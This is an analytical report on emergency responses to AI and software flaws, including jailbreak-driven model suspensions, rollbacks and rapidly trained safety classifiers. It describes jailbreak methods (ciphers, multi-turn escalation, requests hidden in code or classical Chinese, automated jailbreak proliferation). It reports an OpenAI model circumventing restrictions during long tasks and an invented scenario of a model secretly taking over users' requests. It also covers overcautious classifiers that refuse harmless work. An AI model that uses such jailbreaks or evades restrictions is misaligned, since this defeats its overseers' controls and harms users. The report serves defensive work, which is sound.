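Attackers do exploit variants of patched flaws. Stone (2022), then a researcher on Google's Project Zero security team, studied the 18 zero-days found in use in the first half of 2022. A zero-day is a flaw that attackers exploit before a patch exists. At least nine were variants of flaws that vendors had already patched, and four of those were variants of zero-days from 2021. For the whole of 2022, 17 of 41 zero-days were such variants, according to Security Affairs' *In 2022, more than 40% of zero-day exploits used in the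 wild*.

Stone traced several of these failures to their causes. In Windows and in Chromium, the code behind Google's Chrome browser, engineers blocked the path used by the demonstration attack but didn't fix the underlying error, so attackers reached it by another path. On the iPhone, a patch checked whether a size was too large but not whether it was too small. In a separate post, Stone (2022) described a flaw in Apple's Safari browser that engineers fixed in 2013 and accidentally reintroduced in 2016, and that attackers were using in 2022.

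These counts start from successful attacks and leave out every patch that held, so they don't mean that 40% of patches fail. They do show that a reported flaw is a good place for attackers to start looking for the next one. Stone concluded that more thorough patching and testing could have prevented at least half of the zero-days in the first half of 2022.

Fixing one bug can also cause another, whose fix causes a third. Xiao, Zheng and colleagues found such chains in *An Empirical Study of Regression Bug Chains in Linux*, for which they collected 1,579 bugs that had broken something that used to work. Bugs in these chains took 2.4 times as long to fix.

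### How quickly attackers move

This evidence favours slow, careful patching only if attackers are slow too. They often were in 2002, but waiting 10 days for other people to find a patch's faults is now much more dangerous. Google's threat analysts found that the average time from a patch's release to the first exploitation of the flaw fell from 63 days in 2018 to −1 day in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) estimates −7 days for 2025, meaning that attackers began exploiting a flaw, on average, a week before the patch was released.

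That average covers only flaws that attackers went on to exploit, and a few long-running secret attacks can lower it considerably. Most flaws are less urgent. In June 2026 the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, issued a directive for federal agencies to fix the few dangerous flaws much faster and let the others wait (BOD 26-04; CISA, 2026). It did so partly because AI may further shorten the time between a patch and an attack.

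The directive bases each deadline on four factors, which are whether attackers are already exploiting the flaw, whether the public can reach the affected system, whether an attacker can automate the whole attack, and whether success would give the attacker total or only partial control. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* sets out all 16 combinations. If attackers are already exploiting a flaw in a public system, and can automate the attack and gain total control, the agency has three days to fix it and must also check whether someone has already broken in. If nobody is exploiting the flaw and the attacker would gain only partial control, but the system is public and the attack can be automated, the agency has 14 days. If the system is internal, nobody is exploiting the flaw, and attackers can't automate the attack, the agency can wait until the next scheduled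 upgrade.

At one large agency that CISA analysed, 1% of flaws fell into the three-day group and 60% could wait for an upgrade, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. The three-day deadline is still ambitious, given that in 2025 organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on CISA's list of exploited ones, and the median full fix took 43 days. Tod Beardsley, who used to run that list, wrote on LinkedIn that he doubted a hundred agencies could keep to three days. Agencies have until 7 December 2026 to start, and FedRAMP (2026), which approves cloud services for government use, requires matching rules by the same date.

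These deadlines bind the organisations that install patches, so an AI developer can't adopt them directly. The questions are more applicable, especially the first, about active use, which the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale leaves out.

### Four hurried repairs

The emergency repair of Log4Shell, a flaw in the logging software Log4j disclosed in December 2021, took several attempts. Log4j treated certain strings in the text it was logging as instructions to fetch data from another computer, so an attacker could run code on a server by getting it to log the right words. The Apache Software Foundation, Log4j's maintainer, announced version 2.15.0 around 10 December. It closed the main route but left a hole in some unusual configurations. Version 2.16.0, on 13 December, removed the feature that read instructions in logged messages. Apache at first thought the hole left in 2.15.0 could only crash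 a server, then raised its rating to critical when researchers showed that attackers could run code through it. Version 2.17.0 followed within days to stop a different kind of crash, and 2.17.1 closed a narrower route before the end of the month. Apache also had to withdraw some of its early advice, because one of the settings it had recommended as a stopgap didn't block every attack.

Installing 2.15.0 was still the right decision for most people because it stopped the attack that criminals were using that weekend, but assuming that it had fully fixed the problem would have been a mistake.

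Amazon's fix for the same flaw created a new one. The company released a hot patch, a tool that alters programs while they run, so customers could protect Java software without restarting it. The tool looked for any program named "java" and ran it with high privileges. An attacker who controlled one container, a sealed-off compartment on a shared machine, could put a malicious program named "java" in it and take over the whole machine. The attack worked even if the container had never run Java. Researchers at Palo Alto Networks, a security company, reported the problem that December, and Amazon published corrected versions in April 2022.

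On 8 July 2025, Microsoft patched two flaws in SharePoint, its document-sharing server, that a researcher had demonstrated at a hacking contest in May. By 18 July, attackers were using variants of both flaws to break into patched servers. Microsoft began releasing emergency updates on 20 July, which it said contained more robust protections. The updates didn't shut out attackers who had already broken in, because the cryptographic keys they had stolen still worked, so administrators also had to change the keys. Help Net Security notes that at least two groups used the main variant before the emergency updates and three more started using it afterwards. SecurityWeek lists that variant among the three flaws that attackers exploited most often to get into networks in 2025.

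Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites, broke part of its own service on 5 December 2025. Its engineers were protecting customers from a newly announced flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. They gradually released a change that made the company's firewall inspect more of each incoming request. Then they noticed that an internal testing tool couldn't handle the larger amount of data. Nobody needed the tool at the time, so they turned it off, using a system that sends settings to every server within seconds. The new setting triggered an old bug, and for about 25 minutes, sites accounting for roughly 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic returned errors.

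The Cloudflare engineers were careful with the change that looked risky, but a small extra step that looked harmless caused the outage. This should especially concern AI developers, because emergencies involve many such steps.

### What careful teams do now

The standard advice for software teams facing episodes like these is the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2022), known as SP 800-40. The guide distinguishes emergency patching from emergency mitigation, which is for a dangerous flaw that has no usable patch yet. An organisation might disable the vulnerable feature or isolate the machine, then install the patch when it arrives and undo the mitigation. Security staff call such a mitigation a workaround, and it usually comes before the patch.

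Agencies that follow this order can get more time under CISA's deadlines. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* explains that the required timeline changes when the facts do, and one of those facts is whether the system is on the internet. An agency has three days to fix a flaw on a public system if nobody has yet exploited it but attackers could automate an attack and gain total control. Disconnecting the system extends the deadline to 60 days. If attackers are already using the same flaw, disconnecting gains no time, presumably because they may already be inside the system.

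For that last situation, CISA also suggests a timeline. Staff should identify the affected systems within two hours of learning that attackers are exploiting the flaw. During the first day, they should save evidence that a restart would erase, and only then apply the patch. They should have a report on any break-in ready by the third day. An AI developer should likewise save its logs before changing anything.

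The CrowdStrike failure of July 2024 explains why teams insist on staged rollouts. CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Windows. On 19 July it sent customers a small file meant to help the software recognise new attacks, and a fault in the file made their computers crash. The company withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but by then about 8.5 million machines had crashed, on Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike let customers delay new versions of its program, but it treated these files as urgent data and sent them to everyone at once. If it had sent the file to 1% of those machines first, about 85,000 would have crashed, and the company would probably have noticed the fault before sending the file to the rest.

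In an emergency, the rollout stages can be short so that users outside the first group don't wait long for the patch. Machines running CrowdStrike's software crashed almost as soon as they loaded the file, and Cloudflare's errors appeared within minutes, so releasing to a small group for even an hour would have caught either fault. A longer trial makes sense for faults that take days to appear, if a workaround protects users in the meantime.

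Withdrawing CrowdStrike's faulty file protected machines that hadn't yet received it, but couldn't fix those that had already crashed, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand. Before rolling back, a team needs to know that the old version still works, that it can reach the affected systems to restore it, and which problems the old version would bring back. Rolling back a security patch, for example, reopens the vulnerability unless a workaround is still in place.

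The remaining habit is to look for variants before attackers do. Stone recommends starting with the root cause, so that the patch corrects the error and doesn't just stop the demonstration attack. Engineers should then search for the same mistake elsewhere and check the finished patch against the cause. Stone also suggests showing the planned fix to the person who reported the flaw, who may quickly see that it's incomplete. This advice takes little effort to follow, and an AI developer could apply it to a jailbreak on the first day. Stone grants that thoroughness and speed can conflict, and that achieving both takes staff and planning.

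### Where the comparison with AI fails

An AI developer can copy most of these habits, but it can't assume that its patches will behave like software patches. In Li and Paxson's collection, half of the security patches changed no more than about seven lines of code, and 59% stayed within a single function. An engineer could usually point to the mistake. But a dangerous skill in a language model comes from training and is spread over a vast number of weights, mixed with abilities that people want to keep. Ee, O'Brien and colleagues note in *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2023) that the opacity of AI systems makes their failures hard to anticipate, prevent or learn from. Root-cause analysis, on which Stone's other advice depends, is therefore much weaker for AI, and a developer may learn which kinds of prompt draw out the skill without ever learning why they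 work.

An AI developer also can't prove that a repair is complete. An engineer who adds the missing lower limit to the iPhone's size check can verify that it rejects every size below that limit. But nobody can list all the ways of phrasing a dangerous request, and the same prompt may fail once and succeed on the next try. Developers therefore report success rates, such as the 99% for Anthropic's new Fable 5 classifier. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, so the true figure could be much higher or lower. Either way, the developer has to test variants and keep monitoring after release, whereas a software engineer might reasonably consider the bug fixed.

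Much of the 43-day median for exploited software flaws comes from the time many organisations take to install a patch that already exists. The developer of a hosted AI model can instead protect every user within minutes, and undo the change as quickly. It can also keep the fix private. Li and Paxson found that over half of the security patches in their collection were visible in public code more than a week before anyone announced the flaw, which gave attentive attackers a head start. A classifier on the developer's servers reveals less, although attackers can still probe it.

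The same control removes some protection. Beattie's administrators could wait because other people were installing the patch first, and the paper acknowledges that the advice would work less well if everyone followed it. When a developer changes a hosted model for everyone at once, nobody else tries the change first, so the developer is the only tester, as CrowdStrike was on the morning of 19 July. The comparison also fails for open-weight models, but there the reason is that the developer can't make anyone install the corrected version. Users may never install it, and attackers certainly won't.

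Side effects are also harder to detect with AI patches. A bad software patch often crashes something, which alerts engineers. A bad AI patch may make the model refuse a biologist's question, or give a programmer a slightly worse answer, without causing any server errors. Some users will complain and others will quietly leave, but neither will trigger an automatic rollback based on errors, so the developer has to decide in advance how much lost usefulness counts as a failure.

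This also changes the formula, because Beattie and colleagues treat a faulty patch as an accident that people recover from once, whereas an overcautious classifier adds a cost every day until somebody loosens it. The $30,000 a day for the temporary fix in the example is such a cost, and it may be the hardest number to estimate for a real service. The 20% risk of a fault is also uncertain. Software studies have found that between a tenth and a quarter of repairs are faulty, but there is no comparable count for AI models. The share may be higher for AI models, because developers understand them less well than other software and have less practice repairing them.

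The other weak point is *H*, the damage from an attack. Beattie and colleagues observe that recovering from a break-in often amounts to reinstalling the system. If the attack were a release of a dangerous virus, *H* would be so large that no amount of testing could justify a day of exposure. A developer who followed the formula literally would ship an untested patch immediately, and that patch might leave the hole open, as SharePoint's did even after weeks of preparation. For discoveries of that kind, the developer needs a measure it can trust without much testing, even if many people lose something useful for a while. The most dependable measure is to stop serving the capability.

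## Cutting access and rolling back

A developer that stops serving a dangerous capability must also decide how much other use to cut off. It can close one account, block a subject, return everyone to an older model, or switch the model off. O'Brien and colleagues call these measures deployment corrections and sort them into five groups: restrictions on users, limits on how often people can use the model, restrictions on its features, bans on certain uses, and shutdown.

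Developers can combine cutting access with rolling back. In one invented scenario, a company raises the number of requests its customers can make per hour, and some of them use the extra allowance to run networks of agents that destabilise a small country and steal trade secrets. The company restores the old limit for everyone except a list of safety-critical customers, such as emergency services. It spends several months identifying the attackers before raising the limit again.

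The table compares the main measures for a hosted model. The times are rough estimates, based partly on incidents since 2023.

| Measure | Time to take effect | Who loses out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block an account or group | Minutes | The suspects, and anyone blocked by mistake | New accounts, and other people with the same technique |
| Serve only an approved list | Minutes if the list exists, otherwise days or weeks | Everyone not on the list | Stolen accounts of approved users |
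| Cap the number of requests | Minutes | Heavy users | Attacks that need few requests |
| Remove tools, shorten sessions or limit autonomy | Minutes to hours | People with long or complex tasks | Harmful advice that fits in a short answer |
| Send a whole subject to a fallback model | Hours | Everyone who works on that subject | Disguised requests, and anything the fallback model can do |
| Ban certain uses in the terms of service | Hours to announce, much longer to enforce | Customers in those fields | Anyone who ignores the ban |
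| Roll back to an earlier version | About a day | Everyone who relied on the newer one | Faults that both versions share |
| Shut the model down | Hours | Every user | Answers already given, and other companies' models |

Limiting access to approved customers may not keep attackers out, because they could break into those customers' accounts. In another of the scenarios, attackers have a model that is good at hacking, so the company cuts off even its vetted customers. Shutdown can mean withdrawing the model from sale, cutting the power to the machines that run it, destroying it, or promising not to bring it back until independent reviewers agree. If the developer doesn't know whether older versions have the same fault, it may have to withdraw those too.

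O'Brien and colleagues adapted their process for using these measures from a US government guide to computer-security incidents. During preparation, the developer decides what evidence will trigger each measure, who can order it and what customers will use instead. During monitoring, the developer separates real incidents from false alarms. Execution begins with containment, such as closing an attacker's account. In remediation, the developer then fixes the cause and checks that the repair hasn't broken something else. During recovery, outside auditors test the repaired model, and the developer compensates customers and works out why it missed the problem. O'Brien and colleagues want an "extremely high bar" for bringing back a model that has shown it can cause a catastrophe.

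They also want some measures to work without waiting for senior staff. In their last scenario, a model secretly takes over other users' requests at night, while the chief executive is asleep. An automatic rule cuts off most customers when more than 3% of answers get bad ratings, and the security team on duty cuts off the rest.

In two early shutdowns, Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many other products depended on them. Anthropic also suspended Claude Fable 5 three days after its release, but it was already part of GitHub's coding assistant.

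### The order against Fable 5

On Thursday 11 June 2026, Amazon's chief executive told the US Treasury secretary about the jailbreak Amazon's researchers had found. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that officials spent hours early on Friday trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that at 1 pm Eastern time the government gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing a national security threat but giving no details. The formal order arrived at 5:21 pm, and users had lost access by about 10 pm.

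The order was an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence to export a particular product. Anthropic now needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to the models, anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). US export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as a "deemed export". Herrera and Nolan report in *The week that changed AI* (2026) that the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties.

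Under the order, Americans could have kept using both models. But it took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Asking users at login wouldn't have solved the problem, because many never log in to Anthropic's service. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's guide for affected companies, points out that customers had built the models into internal tools and automated agents. An American firm's software could pass a foreign employee's request to Fable 5 without Anthropic knowing who had made it. Anthropic therefore suspended both models for everyone.

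Any restriction on a group of users can fail because a developer can exclude only the people it can identify, and it can't collect identifying information from millions of customers in an afternoon.

Anthropic had a list of vetted organisations for Mythos 5, but those organisations employ foreigners too. The Commerce Department dealt with this on 26 June by dropping the licence requirement for a list of organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. More than 100 US institutions were on the list, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The new letter didn't mention Fable 5.

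The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. According to the German broadcaster DW, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and fix them, to work with the government on procedures for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. The department kept the right to reimpose the controls. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with its new classifier, at first only on Anthropic's own services, not through the big cloud companies.

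By these dates, the controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days and the model was unavailable for 19 days, about six times as long as it had been on sale. The approved American users of Mythos 5 waited 14 days, and Anthropic's foreign partners waited longer.

### Was the suspension justified?

The government's best argument was that Fable 5 was a Mythos-class model with filters around it, and Anthropic had repeatedly described such models as too dangerous to release to the general public. If the filters had failed, attackers might have been able to use the model's dangerous abilities for as long as Anthropic and the government argued. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models did not reach Mythos's level, and that the government wanted to strengthen its own defences before allowing more models at that level. At least five companies besides Amazon had called officials about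 Fable 5.

Officials had also lost confidence in Anthropic's choice of partners. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the government had approved 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms company that the administration suspected of ties to China. The company named in some news accounts denies any link, and a source close to Anthropic said Anthropic had quickly cut off a telecoms company when the government asked. The National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

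This earlier dispute helps to explain why the order covered Mythos 5. The vetted partners already had a model with fewer safeguards, so bypassing Fable 5's filters would have given them nothing new. Cutting off their access makes more sense if officials were worried about who the partners were.

The two sides also disagree about what happened on the Friday. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that Anthropic at first refused to do anything, on the grounds that the issue wasn't real (*They screwed us*, 2026). A source close to Anthropic said the company never refused to resolve it. Anthropic's public objection was broader. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argues that all current safeguards have narrow jailbreaks, so recalling a model for each one would stop nearly every new release.

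In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, defended the order before a House committee, testifying that it was based on the government's evaluation of the risk and not on a phone call (S&P Global, 2026). Kessler confirmed that the order hadn't gone through an interagency review, which the law doesn't require for letters of this kind. Asked who had done the analysis, Kessler pointed to the department's testing centre, CAISI. But by Anthropic's account, CAISI's researchers later praised even the original safeguards, which is hard to reconcile with a threat that justified a 90-minute deadline.

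Many security specialists thought the order was a mistake. On 14 June, a group led by Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, published an open letter asking the commerce secretary and the national cyber director to withdraw the order, SC Media reported. The signatories argued that the government had "taken the best models away from defenders" without any real risk to justify it.

In Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), Stamos argued that officials were alarmed because Fable 5 could write a proof of concept, a short demonstration that someone could exploit a flaw. Attackers can build on these, but security teams also use them to see what to fix. Only the Mythos models could turn a proof of concept into a fully autonomous attack. Stamos added that Chinese open-weight models weren't far behind Fable 5 at analysing flaws, so attackers would still have good tools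 while defenders lost theirs.

In *SANS Threat Analysis Rundown in Review*, a discussion for security staff, O'Connor (2026) adds that sophisticated attackers had already learned to combine several models into capable systems. Defenders who depended on one supervised model were less likely to be able to build a replacement.

This argument is much stronger for Mythos 5 than for Fable 5. The open letter's signatories noted that Fable 5's strict safeguards had been a joke among security professionals on launch day. O'Connor and a colleague later spent weeks testing the model and found that almost any request related to security went to Claude Opus 4.8, which had stayed available throughout the suspension. A security team that lost Fable 5 therefore lost a very good programming assistant but probably little help with finding flaws. The partners who were using Mythos 5 to secure critical software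 lost much more. Their loss is hard to measure because nobody knows which flaws they would have found in those two weeks.

On the published evidence, the suspension did more harm than good. The officials who ordered it had less information on 12 June, and a pause of a day or two while CAISI tested the jailbreak would have been much easier to defend. They could also have asked for a narrower restriction, such as having Opus 4.8 handle any request close to finding software flaws. Many programmers would have noticed the change, but people who used the model for law or biology could have kept using it. It isn't clear whether the government would have accepted this, since it had asked Anthropic either to fix the jailbreak or to withdraw the models.

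### What a rollback needs

For some customers, the suspension worked like a rollback. GitHub (2026) removed Fable 5 from its Copilot coding assistant on 12 June but kept the other Claude models, so programmers could go back to one they had used before.

OpenAI's withdrawal of the GPT-4o update in April 2025 was a rollback in the strict sense. The update had reached users by Friday 25 April, and they used the faulty version for roughly four days before the rollback was complete. OpenAI changed the system prompt first, on the Sunday night, which spared users the worst of the flattery for more than a day.

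The fault was in how GPT-4o behaved, and the model hadn't gained a dangerous capability that would help an attacker. A rollback suited the problem well because the fault came with one update and OpenAI still had the previous version.

Rolling back a model may not remove a dangerous capability, because the older version may already have it. For instance, moving everyone from Fable 5 back to Opus 4.8 left the behaviour in Amazon's report available, because Opus 4.8 could find the same flaws. A developer should run the harmful task on the older version before relying on a rollback. The developer also has to restore that version's safeguards, since a probe built for the new model may not work on the old one.

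The developer also needs enough computers to run the older model. A large model has to be loaded onto many chips before it can answer anyone, and most of the company's chips may be running the version it wants to replace. The company can switch them over in batches to keep the service running, which may be one reason the GPT-4o rollback took about a day.

Rolling back is easier if a fallback model is already running, but that model may not have enough capacity for everyone. Under 5% of Fable 5's sessions fell back to Opus 4.8 at launch, so moving every session there would have multiplied the fallback traffic by more than 20. Opus 4.8's total load would have grown by a smaller factor, because many people were already using it directly. A developer without enough spare capacity would have to ration requests, preferably after deciding which customers, such as hospitals, get priority.

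Customers' own systems also have to work with the replacement model. A company may have written its prompts for the withdrawn model, or built software that expects answers in a certain format. Greenberg Traurig advised customers to find every use of Fable 5 in their systems, including indirect uses through aliases, which are alternative names that may point to the newest model. Before switching, customers also had to check their promises to their own customers, their data-handling rules and any requirement to validate a new model. A bank could need days to approve a replacement that was working within minutes.

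O'Brien and colleagues suggest that developers and safety-critical customers agree in advance on a replacement, such as an older model, ordinary software or a human operator. They also suggest that contracts allow for emergency interruptions. Otherwise, a promise to keep the service running could pressure the developer to bring back a dangerous model.

### Grok's image editing

The restrictions on Grok in January 2026 had the opposite weakness to the Fable 5 suspension. Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into the social network X. Around the start of the year, many users asked it to turn photographs of real people, including children, into sexualised images. xAI knew Grok could edit photographs, since it offered this as a feature, but the safeguards against abuse were much too weak.

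On 9 January, X limited image requests to Grok's public account to paying subscribers. Subscribers could still make the images there, and other people could make them in Grok's separate app. On 14 January, X announced that the account would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes, whether or not the user paid. It also promised to stop users from creating such images in places where they were illegal.

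Nine Reuters reporters then tested the chatbot with photographs of themselves and one another, often telling it that the person in the picture hadn't consented. It produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts (82%) between 14 and 16 January, and for 29 of 43 (67%) on 27 and 28 January. This is strong evidence that the safeguards still didn't work two weeks after the announcement. The reporters ran too few prompts to show with confidence that the safeguards were improving. Reuters also found that Grok's public account was no longer producing sexualised images in such large numbers.

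The restrictions changed who could use the feature and where, but left much of it in place. X and xAI could have turned off all editing of photographs of people, on every version of Grok, until they had a filter that worked. This would have annoyed people who wanted to make harmless edits, such as brightening a holiday picture, but it would also have protected the victims, who could not protect themselves by closing an account or changing a setting.

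### Restoring access under conditions

A developer that has cut access has to decide what would justify restoring it. OpenAI faced this decision in 2026 with an unreleased model, as its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes. The model could work on its own for very long periods, and a limited group of employees was using it under monitoring. It sometimes got round restrictions in ways that the company's tests hadn't covered, so OpenAI paused access.

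It then turned the incidents into new tests and trained the model to retain its instructions better during long tasks. It also built a monitor that follows the whole task, because a monitor that checks one action at a time can miss a harmful plan made of harmless-looking steps. The new monitor can pause the model and alert the user, who decides whether the model may continue.

Before restoring access, OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It then reopened the model to limited internal use, still under monitoring. In July, several weeks later, it reported no serious circumvention since then. OpenAI had deliberately made the first safeguards strict and was gradually reducing unnecessary interruptions.

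This is a good order of work, but there is little evidence that it worked. OpenAI gave no numbers for the replays, and a model may act differently in a replay than it did the first time. OpenAI also judged the severity of the remaining failures itself. For a model with outside users, the independent testing that O'Brien and colleagues recommend would be much more convincing.

The pause was also less disruptive than the suspension of Fable 5, because OpenAI had no customers to compensate and could talk to everyone who lost access. That is a strong argument for using a new model internally before selling it. Stopping research can still be disruptive, though. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, OpenAI later paused two weeks of training and postponed its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) after finding that an upcoming system,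 Astra, might have reached OpenAI's critical threshold for hacking ability. Many research jobs stayed paused until they could meet a tougher security standard.

Under the Commerce Department's conditions for Fable 5, Anthropic promised to cooperate and report in future, and the department could withdraw access again if it didn't. OpenAI's conditions, by contrast, were mostly about whether the repair worked. A developer needs conditions like OpenAI's before it restores access, and it should write them down on the day it cuts access. Otherwise nobody knows what would end the restriction, as happened in the first week of the Fable 5 talks, which reached an impasse with the next steps unclear.

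### Broad cuts and narrow ones

A shutdown is certain but expensive, while a narrower measure costs less and lets some attacks through. The choice depends on how much it lets through. Let *B* be the daily cost of a shutdown in lost use and *N* the daily cost of the narrower measure. Let *a* be the daily chance of a serious attack if the developer does nothing, *H* the cost of that attack, and *l* the share of attacks that get past the narrower measure. The shutdown is the better choice when

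*B* − *N* < *l* · *a* · *H*.

In the earlier example of a developer testing a classifier, the fallback cost $30,000 a day and stopped 90% of attacks, and the daily chance of an attack was 1%. If shutting down the whole model would cost $1 million a day, a shutdown is better than the fallback only when an attack would cost more than $970 million. If the fallback stops only half of the attacks, that threshold falls to $194 million. A developer worried about a stolen customer database should choose the fallback in either case, and one worried about a pandemic should shut the model down.

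The chance *a* should include only attacks that wouldn't happen without this model. Much of the disagreement about Fable 5 is over how large *a* is. Anthropic's comparison with other models implies that *a* is close to zero for the behaviour in Amazon's report, while officials feared that the same technique could unlock abilities no other model had.

On the first day of an emergency, *l* is probably the hardest number to estimate, because the developer doesn't yet know how many ways there are around a new restriction. This favours starting with a broader cut than necessary and narrowing it as test results come in. Starting with narrow restrictions worked badly for Grok, where more people were harmed before each new restriction was added. But the argument for a broad cut holds only if the cut is short. If a shutdown costs $1 million a day, two days to find out whether a filter works may be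 worthwhile, but 19 days would cost $19 million.

Repeated shutdowns also do harm that the formula leaves out. Customers who have lost a model overnight may keep a second supplier, as O'Connor recommends, or move to a less careful company. O'Brien and colleagues worry that the risk of losing customers will make developers hesitate to withdraw a dangerous model, especially as more products come to depend on each model. A developer that shuts down a model after every alarming report may find it harder to do so when the danger is real.

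The best first step is often to turn off a single feature for all users. The developer doesn't have to know who the users are or guess what they intend, so there is less to get wrong, and the rest of the model keeps working. Photo editing is easy to turn off this way because it is a separate feature with its own switch.

Finding software flaws is much harder to separate from ordinary debugging, because both use the same skills and the requests can look almost identical. To block one and still help programmers with the other, the provider has to classify each request.

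## Adding a classifier within days

A classifier suits an emergency because the developer can train it without changing the main model, deploy it to every user at once, and remove it if it works badly. The main difficulty is the shortage of examples. On the first day the developer may have only a handful of prompts from one researcher, but the classifier has to recognise thousands of similar requests that nobody has written yet and let through a far larger number of harmless ones.

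### From a few reports to a working classifier

Anthropic builds its classifiers with a method from *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). Staff first write a "constitution" that lists, in ordinary language, what the classifier should block and what it should allow. For chemical weapons, the blocked list includes purifying restricted chemicals and the allowed list includes high-school chemistry. The allowed list is needed because a classifier trained without one refuses too many harmless requests.

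In July 2026, Anthropic published its rule for Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers, which divides uses into four categories. The classifiers should block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and high-risk dual uses, such as developing exploits. They also block a large part of low-risk dual uses, such as finding flaws that other tools can already find. They aren't meant to block benign uses, such as debugging, analysing logs and fixing known flaws.

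Next, the developer uses the few reported jailbreaks to generate many more. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, call this jailbreak proliferation. They give a language model one jailbreak and ask it to summarise the strategy, then to write a new prompt that uses the same strategy to request something else. The developer needs to check the new prompts, because some may be harmless. In one case, the model was supposed to write a jailbreak asking for bomb instructions, but instead asked how to build a household device that would warn the neighbours in an emergency. Labelling that prompt as harmful would train the classifier to block harmless questions.

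The classifier also needs harmless examples that resemble attacks. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how Sangfor, a Chinese security company, produces them for a classifier that protects its customers' chatbots. Some attackers were hiding harmful requests in classical Chinese. From at least 30 examples, Sangfor's system identified features that made the text classical, such as archaic words and sentence order. It then rewrote ordinary requests, both harmful and harmless, in that style so that the classifier wouldn't treat the style as a sign of danger.

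When a new threat is defined by its subject rather than its style, the harmless examples must be about the same subject. Sangfor, for example, matched requests for help with gambling to requests for material that discourages it. If the harmless examples had been about cooking or travel, the classifier could have passed its tests by blocking every mention of gambling.

Training comes next and is fairly quick. Each round at Sangfor starts with about 4,000 generated examples. The system keeps all the examples that the current classifier labels wrongly or with low confidence, plus some of the easy ones, and trains a new classifier on these and the examples from every earlier round. A typical round takes about 16 hours: two for staff to confirm the threat and prepare examples, five to generate the data, three to check it and six to train. The same job used to take Sangfor's staff 40 to 90 hours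 by hand.

The trained classifier gives each request a score, and the developer has to choose the score at which it blocks. One way is to set a limit on false positives, then find the threshold that catches the most attacks within it. Sharma and colleagues did this for their second system, allowing refusals in ordinary multi-turn chats to rise by no more than half a percentage point. Their first prototype had put robustness ahead of everything else and refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. The second system had a much longer list of harmless subjects as well as new thresholds. It raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points and still blocked over 95% of the test jailbreaks, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers.

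Finally, the developer decides whether to refuse a blocked request or send it to a weaker model. With the weaker model as a fallback, users still get an answer, so the developer can set a stricter threshold. The fallback prevents harm only if the weaker model can't do the dangerous task.

A developer can also have a second classifier check the first. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a classifier that needs little compute reads all traffic and passes about 10% of it to a better one that needs more. Only the second can block. A hurriedly trained classifier might be safest in the first position, where its mistakes use some computing time instead of causing a refusal. The second could be a large language model with instructions describing the new attack, which takes much less compute to run on a tenth of traffic than on all of it.

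### The first direct test

Peng and colleagues built a benchmark to measure how well a defence adapts when given only a few successful attacks. They used six kinds of jailbreak, including ones that hide a harmful request inside code to be completed, work towards the forbidden subject over several turns, or write the request in a cipher. For each kind, they also held back a variant for testing. For example, they might give the defence requests in a Caesar cipher and then test it on requests in Morse code.

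The attacks targeted three language models, including GPT-4o, each protected by the same input classifier, Meta's Llama Guard 2. Peng and colleagues compared five ways of updating the defence, all using generated examples.

| Defence | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained classifier | Trains the input classifier on the new jailbreaks and on harmless prompts | Best on both seen attacks and variants |
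| Text patterns | A language model writes search patterns that match the jailbreaks | Very good on seen attacks, much worse on variants |
| Embedding classifier | A simple statistical model judges a numerical summary of the prompt | Much worse on variants |
| Examples in the prompt | The classifier sees the five most similar known attacks before it judges | Lost less on variants than text patterns did |
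| Defensive suffix | The service adds a reminder to the end of the user's prompt | Sometimes better on variants, but gained little from more generated examples |

Retraining the classifier on one example of each kind of jailbreak cut the success rate of those attacks by 99.6% and that of variants by 93.6%. The variants still had 6.4% of their original success rate, 16 times the 0.4% that remained for the attacks used in training.

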